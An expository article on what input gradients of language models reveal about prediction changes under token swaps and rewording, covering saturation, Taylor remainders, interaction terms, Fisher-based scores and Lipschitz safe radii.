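# Input gradients of language models and what they reveal about behaviour when the input changes

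## Tokens, embeddings and the gradient with respect to the input

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next unit of text. The network computes with numbers, so the text must first be converted into lists of numbers. The input gradient is the set of derivatives of one output number, such as the score of a particular next word, with respect to those input numbers. It gives the rate at which the output would change under a very small change to the input, and the direction of input change that would change the output fastest.

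Researchers use input gradients to search for edits that break a prediction and to score how much it depends on each word. Some also use them to measure how fragile a prediction is. All three uses assume that the gradient at one text is informative about what happens at another. But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and people who reword a question replace whole words. The central question about input gradients is how well they can predict failure after a change that large.

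### From text to probabilities

The first step is to split the text into tokens, the units that the model processes as single symbols. A token can be a word, part of a word or a character. Harbecke (2021) points out in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* that the right size is not obvious. Many systems use parts of words, because words with a common root then share tokens. Each token has an index number in a fixed vocabulary.

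A token's index is unsuitable for arithmetic because token 512 is not twice token 256 in any meaningful sense. A one-hot vector avoids this problem by having one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's position and a 0 everywhere else. One-hot vectors keep tokens distinct but carry no information about which tokens are similar. The model therefore multiplies the one-hot vector by a learned table with one row per token. This multiplication selects the token's row, which is called its embedding. An embedding has far fewer entries than a one-hot vector, and related tokens tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions.

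Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, write the rest of the computation compactly. The embeddings x1, x2, …, xT of a prompt with T tokens go through the network's layers and come out as one vector y at the last position. A second table W, again with one row per vocabulary token, turns y into a list of raw scores, z = Wy. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

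p(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(k), where the sum runs over all tokens k.

A text classifier ends the same way, with a handful of classes in place of the vocabulary.

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The useful quantity for studying failure is therefore the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the other answers. The model's top answer changes from correct to wrong when the margin falls below zero.

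### One backward pass

If F is one number from the model's output, the input gradient at position t is g = ∂F/∂x, where x is the embedding at that position. It has as many entries as the embedding. The gradient is taken with respect to embeddings because token indices are whole numbers, which can't change by tiny amounts. The documentation of LXT, a code library for tracing a model's outputs back to its inputs, notes that the software library PyTorch cannot compute gradients for integer indices.

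Backpropagation computes the gradient in two passes. The model first runs forward as usual and keeps its intermediate results. The backward pass then starts from F and moves back through the layers, multiplying by each layer's local derivative according to the chain rule, until it reaches the embeddings. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every position, even in a prompt of a thousand tokens. In an example that Liu and colleagues timed on a single graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027. Blanking out tokens one at a time and rerunning the model takes n + 1 forward passes for n tokens (Bastings and Filippova, 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room*).

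Training uses the same sweep to adjust the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. The sweep starts from the loss, which measures how wrong the model was on known examples, and computes derivatives with respect to the weights. The training procedure then shifts the weights a little to lower the loss. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) stresses that for an input gradient the weights stay fixed and the input varies. The sweep can also start from the prediction, which needs no correct label, and *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) makes this contrast with training explicitly. Liu and colleagues do not compute the weight derivatives at all, which helps explain why their method needs little computation.

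The backward pass runs through every layer, so computing it requires the model's weights. A customer who only exchanges text with a company's server cannot do it. In *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, the only option for a model that returns no gradients is LIME, which perturbs the text many times and fits a simple linear model to the results. Outside researchers therefore mostly study gradients in models with downloadable weights, such as GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and can't check directly whether closed commercial models behave the same way.

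### The gradient norm and the Jacobian

A gradient with thousands of entries per token is hard to read, so researchers usually reduce it to one number per token. The most common choice is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A tiny step d in the embedding changes F by approximately g · d, the sum of the products of matching entries of the gradient g and the step d. Among steps of the same length, this sum is largest when d points along g, and it then equals the length of g times the length of d. The L2 norm of the gradient is therefore the maximum rate at which F can change per unit of distance for a tiny step.

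Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a page of course notes on attribution, gives an example for the prompt "The cat sat on the mat", with "because" as the predicted next token:

| Token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

There is no model named in the notes, so the numbers are only an example of the format, not measurements. "Cat" and "mat" are listed in the comment as the most influential tokens, but in the order given, the 0.40 belongs to the second "the". If the numbers are L2 norms, a step of length 0.01 in the embedding of "cat" would change the output by at most about 0.0035, and the same step at "on" would change it by less than a quarter of that. The norm of the whole input gradient, across all six positions, would be the square root of the sum of the squared norms, about 0.57.

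Other conventions include the L2 norm of each token's gradient, used in the software toolkit *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), and the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, used in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022). The two can rank the same tokens differently, and their values are not comparable.

The gradients of several outputs form a matrix called the Jacobian, with one row per output. For the final vector y, each input position has its own Jacobian J, with one row per entry of y. Computing all of J would take one backward pass per row, which is a lot of computation for a large model. Liu and colleagues instead choose a direction v in the output space and compute only the product of v with J, which takes a single backward pass. If v is the row of W for a given token, the product is the input gradient of that token's logit.

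### The gradient depends on which output is differentiated

"The gradient of the model" is ambiguous unless we specify which number F is being differentiated, and authors choose differently. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, differentiate a class probability. Simonyan and colleagues use the raw class score. When they generated images to maximise a class, they avoided the probability because it can rise when the scores of other classes fall. *AllenNLP Interpret* uses the loss, with the model's own answer in place of the correct label. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) differentiates the log-probability of a token with respect to the internal vectors at successive layers of Llama-3.2-3B. The gradient norm is higher in the early layers than in the late ones.

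These choices are related by simple formulas. Writing ∇ for "the input gradient of", the softmax gives

∇ log p(a) = ∇z(a) − Σ p(k) ∇z(k).

So the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the token's own logit minus a weighted average of everyone's. The usual loss is −log p(a), which has a gradient of the same length pointing the other way. With only two candidate answers the formula shrinks to

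∇ log p(a) = (1 − p(a)) × ∇margin.

The factor in front can make the log-probability's gradient small even when the margin's gradient is large. Suppose the margin's gradient has norm 4 at two inputs. The log-probability's gradient has norm 2 where the probability is 0.5, but only 0.004 where it is 0.999. A tiny loss gradient may therefore reflect only the model's confidence, and doesn't show that its prediction is stable when the input changes.

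The choice of which output to differentiate also affects which input words stand out. Yin and Neubig gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Scores built from the gradient of that one word's output are usually highest for the token just before it, here "from". That token explains why a verb in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb is "barking". They then differentiated the output for "barking" minus the output for an alternative, which is a margin when the alternative is the strongest rival. The word "dog" stood out as evidence for "barking" over "crying", and "stop" as evidence for "barking" over "walking". They also tested 12 kinds of grammatical contrast in which the deciding word is known in advance, such as the noun that a pronoun must agree with. In both GPT-2 and the similar model GPT-Neo, the difference-based scores generally identified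 the deciding word better, while the single-output scores did not always do better than random numbers.

One natural-sounding choice of F always has a gradient of zero at the starting text. This F measures how far the whole list of probabilities moves from its starting values, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. The divergence is zero at the starting text and can't go below zero, so the starting text is a minimum and the gradient there is zero for every token of every prompt. Liu and colleagues therefore have to use second derivatives.

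### Sensitivity and saliency

Bastings and Filippova distinguish two kinds of word importance that are often confused, sensitivity and saliency. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes, and the norm of the gradient measures it. Saliency is how much a given word contributed to the output the model produced. One common attribution method for measuring saliency is gradient times input, the dot product of a token's gradient with its embedding.

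The plain gradient and gradient times input can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. For F = 5a + b at a = 0 and b = 4, the gradient is 5 for a and 1 for b, so F is five times as sensitive to a as to b. Gradient times input is 0 for a and 4 for b, because all of the output comes from b. Gradient times input is therefore the better guide to why the output is 4, and the plain gradient is the better guide to what a small disturbance could do.

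The norm also discards the sign. The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial runs a small sentiment classifier on "a sometimes tedious film" and then replaces "tedious" with "exciting". The prediction changes from negative to positive with high confidence, and the signed scores shift substantially, but the gradient norms barely change. This can happen because the norm measures only how sensitive the model is to small changes in the input, and a model can be about equally sensitive around a negative review and a positive one.

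Terminology in the literature is inconsistent, and many papers call the size of the gradient "saliency", though by this distinction it is a sensitivity. Sensitivity is the relevant notion for predicting what a change of wording will do, so the gradient norm is the obvious first measure to try.

### Where the idea came from

Baehrens and colleagues compared their method to the long-standing statistical practice of measuring how much an estimate shifts when one data point is removed. They instead moved a data point slightly and observed how the classifier's prediction changed. In one test, they examined predictions of whether chemical compounds cause mutations. Compounds containing an epoxide mostly had positive gradients for that feature, meaning that more of it raised the predicted danger. In steroids the gradients were slightly below zero, which fits what chemists already knew, that steroids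 are immune to this effect. The paper also notes that the gradient can miss the effect of larger changes. At the centre of a cluster of points with another class on either side, the class probability peaks and the gradient is zero, even though a large enough move in either direction changes the prediction. Saturation, where the output is nearly flat around the input, causes the same problem in neural networks.

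Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image classifiers. They reasoned that the weight on a pixel in a linear model shows the pixel's importance. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it near a particular image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. Bright spots in the resulting "saliency map" mark pixels where a small change affects the class score most. Combined with a colour-based method to fill in outlines, the maps located objects in a public competition with an error of 46.4 per cent, though the network had not been trained on object locations. The winner, which had been, reached 29.9 per cent.

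Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, applied the method to text by using word embeddings in place of pixels. They trained three small networks to classify sentiment. For "I hate the movie", all three had their largest gradients at "hate". For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had large gradients only in the second clause, even though the first clause determined the classification. The network correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative, but classified the second clause alone as positive with high confidence. Li and colleagues attributed this mismatch to the derivative being only a rough approximation when a network is highly nonlinear.

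### Small steps and whole words

Slightly brightening a pixel in an image produces another image, but slightly moving the embedding of "hate" generally produces a vector that matches no word. This difference matters for every method built on input gradients. Harbecke gives a short proof that texts are isolated points in embedding space. The vocabulary and the maximum text length are finite, so there are finitely many possible texts, and the smallest distance between distinct points in a finite set is greater than zero. The infinitesimal steps that a gradient describes therefore never reach another text.

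From this Harbecke concludes that gradient-based explanations have no theoretical justification for language, while granting that local behaviour sometimes indicates behaviour further away and that one has to check. The geometry is beyond dispute, but the conclusion is probably too strong, because the network also computes an output for every point in the empty space, and a slope measured at "hate" could still be a fair guide to the output at "love". Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings gives a first-order estimate of the change in output, and its accuracy depends on how much the function curves between them.

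## What a gradient at one input proves about a nearby input

The definition of a derivative guarantees that for any tolerance, say 1 per cent, there is a distance within which the error of the linear estimate is less than 1 per cent of the length of the step. But the gradient does not determine that distance. Two functions can have the same value and the same gradient at one text and completely different values one token away. Any conclusion about a real change of wording therefore also requires information about how quickly the gradient changes between the two inputs.

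### The first-order estimate and its remainder

Let x be the embeddings of the original prompt and x + d the embeddings after the change. We can follow the output F along the straight line between them by writing φ(t) = F(x + td), with t running from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is φ′(0) = g · d, where g is the input gradient. The second derivative is φ″(t) = dᵀH(x + td)d, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of F. Integrating twice gives the Taylor expansion:

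F(x + d) = F(x) + g · d + R, where R = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) dᵀH(x + td)d dt.

The term g · d is the first-order estimate of the change, and R is the remainder. If the curvature along the line never exceeds M, meaning that |dᵀHd| ≤ M‖d‖² at every point on it, then |R| ≤ ½M‖d‖². Halving the step halves the estimate but quarters the bound on the error, which is why linear estimates work well for tiny steps. But M depends on the whole line, and the gradient at the start does not determine it.

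The formula also requires F to be smooth. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examines the standard parts of a language model and finds that most are smooth, including the softmax and the common activation functions GELU and SiLU. Older networks often use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A network of only ReLU and linear layers consists of linear pieces joined at creases. Its Hessian is zero almost everywhere, and all of the error comes from crossing creases, so a Hessian of zero at the input proves nothing about what happens when a token is replaced with a nearby one.

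Zhang and Wang study changes to a model's internal numbers rather than to its input embeddings, but the same mathematics applies. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts, copies the output of one component from one run into the other, and records how much the final output changes. Attribution patching uses the first-order estimate of that change instead of running the model with the copied output. Zhang and Wang split the estimate's error into ½dᵀH(x)d, with the Hessian taken at the starting point, and a remainder of at most L₃‖d‖³/6, where L₃ caps how fast the Hessian changes along the line. They estimated L₃ by probing the Hessian at three points, and the resulting cap held for 82 per cent of the cases they checked in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. The cap is not guaranteed to hold in every case, because three probes can miss the place where the Hessian changes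 fastest.

Some papers state the remainder but leave it out of their methods. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), for example, scores the tokens in a model's written reasoning using only first-order gradients, and gives explicit remainder bounds in an appendix. Those bounds require smoothness, which the paper calls a "working assumption".

### The estimate for a token swap

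Replacing token a with token b at one position changes the embedding there from e(a) to e(b) and leaves the other positions alone. The step is d = e(b) − e(a), so the estimate is

change in F ≈ (e(b) − e(a)) · g,

where g is now the gradient at that position. The same number comes from differentiating with respect to the one-hot vector. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, note that this is possible because multiplying the one-hot vector o by the embedding table, unlike looking up a row, has a derivative. Raising entry k of o by a small amount adds that amount of e(k) to the embedding. By the chain rule,

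∂F/∂o(k) = e(k) · g.

Subtracting the derivative for a from the derivative for b gives the swap estimate, (e(b) − e(a)) · g. For example, if e(a) = (1, 0), e(b) = (0, 2) and g = (0.3, −0.1), the one-hot derivatives are 0.3 for a and −0.2 for b, so the swap estimate is −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5. The dot product of the step e(b) − e(a) = (−1, 2) with g is also −0.5. The derivative for b alone is the rate of change when a little of b is added and all of a stays in place.

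The formula is popular because it takes little computation. Multiplying g by the whole embedding table gives an estimate for every possible replacement at a position. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,522, one backward pass and some multiplication yield about 610,000 estimates, each of which would otherwise take a forward pass. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses the formula to pick the position and replacement with the largest estimated increase in loss, and credits it to HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) compares each token of an answer with a neutral one to find which tokens raised the score from a reward model, a network that grades answers during training.

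If the aim is only to rank replacements at one position, e(a) can be dropped because it is the same for all of them. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) uses this shortcut in its attack, then runs the model on the 50 best candidates because the approximation is "imperfect". It describes a shortlist of at least 10 as critical to strong results. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) also shortlists 50 candidates and tests them directly. A single forward pass gives the exact effect of any one swap, so the estimate is useful mainly when there are too many candidates to run.

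*Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) compares some estimated changes in loss with the real changes. It substitutes words in film-review sentences to lower the loss of an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time.

| State of the network | Loss before | Loss after | Real change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.6931 | 0.6833 | −0.0098 | −0.0004 |
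| Trained, case 1 | 0.4457 | 0.0782 | −0.3675 | −0.0012 |
| Trained, case 2 | 0.4905 | 0.0714 | −0.4191 | −0.0379 |

The estimate has the right sign in all three rows, but it is too small by a factor of about 25 in the first, 300 in the second and 11 in the third. These are only three cases from a small, old network, but they show that an estimate can be good enough to choose a direction and still be useless for predicting how far the output will move.

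### The Cauchy–Schwarz ceiling

A researcher who doesn't know which change is coming can still try to cap its effect. The product g · d equals ‖g‖ ‖d‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the step. A cosine is never larger than 1, which gives the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|g · d| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖d‖.

The two sides are equal when d points along g or directly against it. But the inequality caps the first-order estimate, and the real change also includes the remainder:

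|F(x + d) − F(x)| ≤ ‖g‖ ‖d‖ + |R|.

Without |R| on the right, the inequality can be false. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* omits this term. It uses a first-order expansion around one prompt to estimate the next token's log-probability for a differently worded prompt with the same meaning, then describes the gradient norm times the distance as an upper bound on the real difference. It justifies this by saying that the two prompts lie close together, but its own measurements in Llama-3.2-3B show the distance between the prompts' internal vectors growing from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Although the product isn't a bound, it may still be a useful score of sensitivity.

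A high ceiling doesn't mean the output will change much either, because most steps are far from parallel to the gradient. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) derives the approximate variance of the log-probability, σ²‖g‖², when every entry of the input receives independent noise with a small standard deviation σ. A typical change is therefore about σ‖g‖. With D entries, the noise vector has a length of about σ√D, so the ceiling is about σ√D‖g‖. For D = 4,096, the ceiling is 64 times the typical change. We can't tell from the gradient norm alone where a token swap falls between random noise and the worst possible step.

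The ceiling does hold if it uses the largest gradient norm anywhere on the line between the two inputs. The real change is at most ‖d‖ times that norm, because the average slope along a line can't exceed the steepest slope on it. The largest gradient norm over a whole region gives a Lipschitz constant, which is much harder to compute than one gradient.

### The distance to a changed answer

For predicting failure, the interesting question is usually whether the top answer changes. Let m be the margin and g its gradient. To first order, the answer changes when m + g · d = 0. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then requires ‖g‖ ‖d‖ ≥ m, so the shortest step that could do it has length

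‖d‖ = m / ‖g‖,

and it points directly against the gradient. With a margin of 3 and a gradient norm of 0.6, the estimated distance is 5.

Unlike the gradient norm alone, the ratio of the margin to its gradient norm doesn't change when all the logits are scaled by the same factor. If we doubled all of a model's logits, the margin and its gradient norm would both double, but the top answer for every input would stay the same. A large gradient norm can therefore reflect the scale of the logits rather than fragility.

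With more than two possible answers, the second-highest-scoring answer is not always the one that the smallest change to the input would produce. Suppose answer B scores 2 below the correct answer and the gradient of that difference has norm 1, while answer C scores 3 below and the gradient norm is 3. Dividing each difference by its gradient norm gives an estimated distance of 2 for B but only 1 for C. The calculation therefore has to cover every serious alternative, which takes one backward pass each.

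In a linear model, the ratio of the margin to the length of its gradient is the exact distance to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. The gradient is perpendicular to the surface of equal output that passes through the input. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes input gradients as perpendicular to the decision boundary, but that boundary may be further away and slope differently. Curvature can also bring the boundary closer than the ratio suggests, so the ratio is only an estimate, and a smaller change to the input could still change the answer. If the margin is 3 − 0.6s − 0.1s² after a step of length s, the estimate is 3 / 0.6 = 5, but the answer changes at about 3.2.

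### Saturation

For a model with two possible answers and a margin of 8, the probability of the correct answer is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸) = 0.9997. The slope of this probability with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), about 0.00034. If a token swap lowers the margin by 10, to −2, the first-order estimate is that the probability falls by 0.003. It actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12, and the model gives the wrong answer. The estimate is too small by a factor of more than 250 because the probability curve is almost flat at a margin of 8 but steep near 0.

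The result depends heavily on which output we differentiate:

| Output differentiated | Slope per unit of margin | Predicted change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.00034 | −0.003 | −0.88 |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | 0.00034 | −0.003 | −2.13 |
| Log-probability of the rival | −0.9997 | +10.0 | +7.9 |
| Margin | 1 | −10 | −10 |

Taking the logarithm doesn't help for the answer the model is already sure of. It works far better for the rival answer, whose log-probability still has room to rise. The margin's gradient gives an exact prediction here because the example assumes that the margin changes linearly and that all the curvature comes from the final softmax.

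The same choice distorts the estimated distance to the point where the answer changes. Dividing the probability's gap to 0.5 by its slope gives about 1,490 units of margin, when the true distance is 8.

Ross and colleagues observed this pattern in small networks on two-dimensional data. Gradients of the probability were sharpest near the decision boundary, while gradients of log-probabilities were more even within each class's region. They warn that input gradients far from the boundary can be too small to be informative. Their training method differentiates the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes. With two classes, the gradient of that sum is (1 − 2p) times the gradient of the margin. At p = 0.9997 it is almost as large as the margin gradient, so high confidence doesn't shrink it. It is zero at p = 0.5, where the model is undecided.

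### Interaction between tokens

Now let the output be the product F = xy, where x and y are numbers that depend on two different tokens. At (1, 1), the output is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1). Moving to (−1, −1) is a step of (−2, −2), so the first-order estimate of the change in output is −4. But (−1) × (−1) is also 1, so the actual change is 0.

In a crude linguistic version, x records whether a sentence contains a negation and y records whether its adjective is positive. "The film is good" and "the film is not bad" then get the same score. Starting from the first sentence, adding "not" alone or replacing "good" with "bad" alone reverses the verdict, and the gradient correctly predicts a change of −2 in each case. For both changes together, the gradient predicts −4, but the score stays the same. A researcher who checked the linear estimate only one token at a time would miss this error.

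The Hessian of xy has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so the remainder is the product of the two steps, (−2) × (−2) = 4, which exactly cancels the estimate of −4. Interaction can also change the output where the gradient predicts no change. The gradient of xy is zero at (0, 0), yet moving to (1, 1) raises the output by 1.

Changing tokens i and j together adds a term of the form d(i)ᵀH(i, j)d(j), where H(i, j) is the block of the Hessian that links the two positions. Ten changed tokens give 45 such terms. Zhang and Wang leave out the equivalent terms for pairs of internal components, because the number of computations needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components. Omitting pair terms is a serious gap for ordinary rewording, since a paraphrase usually changes several tokens at once. It often adds or removes tokens too, which shifts the later tokens'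 positions, so the swap formula no longer applies directly.

### What differentiating the margin leaves unsolved

Differentiating the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival, removes the saturation caused by the final softmax. It doesn't account for interactions between tokens, because the margin can itself be a product of several tokens' effects. It also misses a rise in another rival's logit. For example, if the correct answer has a logit of 5 and its rivals have 3 and 1, the margin is 2. A token swap that raises only the lowest logit, by 6, changes the margin to −2, but the gradient of the original difference doesn't reflect this because that difference leaves out the third logit.

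Saturation can also occur inside the network, many layers before the output. In an attention layer, each position compares a query vector with the key vectors of the positions it can draw on, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights. If there are two positions and their scores differ by 8, the higher-scoring one gets 0.9997 of the weight, and the gradient through the softmax is close to zero, as in the earlier example. *AtP\** (2024) reports that the linear estimate is especially poor in this case and can make important components look unimportant. Its remedy is to compute the change in attention weights exactly and use a gradient only for the rest of the network.

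*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) retrained GPT-2 Small to work without layer normalisation and found, to the authors' surprise, that first-order estimates were no more accurate than before. Layer normalisation had seemed another plausible source of error because it rescales each internal vector to a standard size, so stretching the vector has almost no effect on the output and the derivative in that direction vanishes. The result shows that the problem isn't confined to one kind of layer. Zhang and Wang reached a similar conclusion when they found a correlation of only 0.04 between the curvature at a changed neuron and the curvature of the whole network's response to it.

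For a known step d, second derivatives can help detect an unreliable first-order estimate. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term, ½dᵀHd, by the size of the first-order estimate and treat a high ratio as a warning. They compute the second-order term with two backward passes, without building the Hessian H. In the product example the ratio is 1, and adding the second-order term gives the exact answer. In the saturation example the ratio is 5, which is a clear warning, but the corrected estimate is a fall of 0.02 when the real fall is 0.88, because the second derivative is also tiny on the flat part of the curve.

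Real models show both outcomes. In a task where GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the right name, the second-order term reduced the error from 18 to 12 per cent, and splitting the step into five parts reduced it to 3. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent, and using five parts brought it down only to 18. The ratio detected estimates that were off by more than half with an AUROC of 0.70 in Pythia-410M. At the recommended threshold it flagged 89 per cent of them, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were off by that much. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) instead uses a small number of real interventions to learn how the estimates tend to err.

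### Changes in the whole distribution

A margin compares only two answers. For open-ended text, where many continuations are acceptable, we may want to know how much the whole probability distribution changes. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but its gradient is zero at the starting input, so we use its second-order approximation instead.

Let p be the old probabilities, which stay fixed, and q the new ones, produced by logits z. The divergence is

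D = Σ p(i) log p(i) − Σ p(i) z(i) + log Σ exp z(k).

Its derivative with respect to z(i) is q(i) − p(i). At the starting input q equals p, so these derivatives are all zero, and by the chain rule the gradient with respect to every embedding is zero too. The second derivative with respect to z is the matrix diag(q) − qqᵀ, where diag(q) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it is generally not zero.

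The next step is to carry it back to the input. Since z = Wy, the second derivative with respect to the model's final vector y at the starting input is

I = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

This is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the probabilities respond to small movements of y in each direction. Finally, y depends on the embedding at position t through the Jacobian J. Differentiating D twice through this dependence produces two terms. One is JᵀIJ. The other multiplies the network's own curvature by the first derivative of D, which is zero, so it disappears. For a small step d in the embedding we therefore have

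D ≈ ½ dᵀJᵀIJd.

Liu and colleagues point out that JᵀIJ is the exact Hessian of the divergence at the starting input, even though computing it takes only first derivatives of the network. The vector WJd lists the first-order changes in all the logits, and the divergence is approximately half their variance, weighted by the probabilities at the starting input. If every logit rises equally, the variance is zero and the distribution doesn't change.

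Averaged over random directions of d, the divergence is proportional to the trace of JᵀIJ. This trace equals the sum of λ‖uᵀJ‖² over the eigenvectors u of I, where the eigenvalue λ measures how strongly moving y along u changes the probabilities. Computing the full sum would take a backward pass for every eigenvector. Liu and colleagues' Fisher Scope uses only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue and scores each token by ‖uᵀJ‖, which takes one pass. Across 1,000 passages in Llama-3.2 1B, that eigenvector accounted for about 37 per cent of the eigenvalues' total on average, and the top ten for about 65 per cent. Liu and colleagues kept only one because adding more barely improved their test results.

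The "exact Hessian" is exact only at the starting input. Away from that input, the formula treats the network as linear, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. Saturation can also make the formula underestimate the effect of a change. In the two-answer example, the variance is p(1 − p) × 10², so the predicted divergence is 0.017, while the actual divergence is 2.12. Because a variance is never negative, the score also can't distinguish a token that would make the answer worse from one that would improve it.

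### How far apart tokens are

This matters because even neighbouring tokens are too far apart for the linear estimate to hold between them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the gaps in BERT-tiny, a very small language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, taking distance as the largest change in any single entry of the embedding. The closest two tokens are 0.030 apart, and the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106. The paper analyses disturbances of 0.001 to 0.002, which is 3 to 7 per cent of the smallest gap and 1 to 2 per cent of the median one. It states that its analysis covers continuous disturbances and not word substitutions. The gaps can be larger still when a person rewords a question, since the new token need not be the one with the closest embedding.

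*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that larger models have some token pairs whose embeddings are so close that swapping them should hardly affect the output, but concludes that these pairs make up only a small fraction of possible substitutions.

A function can be nearly straight over a long distance, so these distances don't settle how far the linear estimate stays accurate. The best measurements of its accuracy come from inside models. Zhang and Wang replaced one token or swapped a name, then compared estimated and real effects for the five most influential components in each of 14 combinations of model and task. The average error ranged from 7 per cent of the spread of real effects, for Gemma-2-2B comparing numbers, to 69 per cent, for Pythia-410M recalling facts. They differentiated the log-probability of the correct token, so part of this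 error may come from the final softmax and would disappear if they used a margin instead, though probably not all of it would. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) examined connections between components, including on a task scored by a difference of logits. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large as those effects overall. In the outliers that were traced, the output levelled off along the path, so the initial slope overestimated the change.

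In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on prompts damaged by deleting, replacing or misspelling words or by inserting irrelevant sentences. They moved the internal vector at the last position different distances from its value on the clean prompt towards its value on the damaged one. A quarter of the way along, the linear estimate closely matched the real change in the logit, whether or not the model answered the damaged prompt correctly. At the full distance, the estimate's errors were about eight times larger for prompts the model got wrong than for those it got right. If this carries over to input gradients, the linear estimate is least accurate for the changes that cause failures.

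Garg and Beck argue that the failed prompts met more curvature and had not simply moved further, because the ratio between the two groups' errors grew with the step. That inference is weak, because the ratio can grow even when every prompt has the same error curve. Suppose the error after a distance s is s² + s³ for every prompt, and at the full step the failed prompts move a distance of 2 while the others move 1. The ratio of the errors is then 4.8 at a quarter of the step and 6 at the full step. The experiment also doesn't show how well a gradient at the embeddings would do, because it changed only the vector at the last position, and the damaged words were elsewhere in the prompt. Near the input, the damage has hardly affected that vector yet, which may be why the two groups looked almost identical in the first layer.

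## Bounds that hold across a whole neighbourhood

A gradient at one input supports a guarantee about nearby inputs only together with a Lipschitz constant, which limits the slope everywhere between them.

### From a slope to a safe radius

A function f has the global Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number for which

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ K‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. A local Lipschitz constant requires this only for pairs inside some region, usually a ball of radius r around one input. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give tanh as a function with a finite global constant, because its slope has a ceiling. The exponential function has none, because its slope grows without limit.

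The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on a ball is the largest Jacobian norm at any point in the ball. The norm of a matrix here is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and for a function with a single output it is the gradient norm. The norm at the starting input is therefore a lower bound on the constant and can be far below it. For example, the sigmoid function, which turns a two-answer margin into a probability, has a global Lipschitz constant of 1/4, as the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) shows. At a margin of 8, its slope is 0.00034, about 750 times smaller.

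Some authors use "local Lipschitz constant" differently. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) defines it at a point as the limit of the Lipschitz constant over a ball around that point as the ball shrinks to nothing, which is the Jacobian norm there. Defined this way, the constant adds no information to the gradient and gives no guarantee about another text.

With a constant for a real ball, the guarantee takes two lines. Let m be the margin at the original input and L the margin's local constant on a ball of radius r. At any distance s up to r, the margin is at least m − Ls, which stays positive while s < m/L. The correct answer therefore keeps its lead over that rival within a radius of

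min(r, m/L).

With several rivals, the safe radius is the smallest of the radii calculated for each rival. If we only have a constant K for the whole list of logits, the difference between any two logits has a constant of at most √2·K, and the safe radius is the smaller of m/(√2·K) and r.

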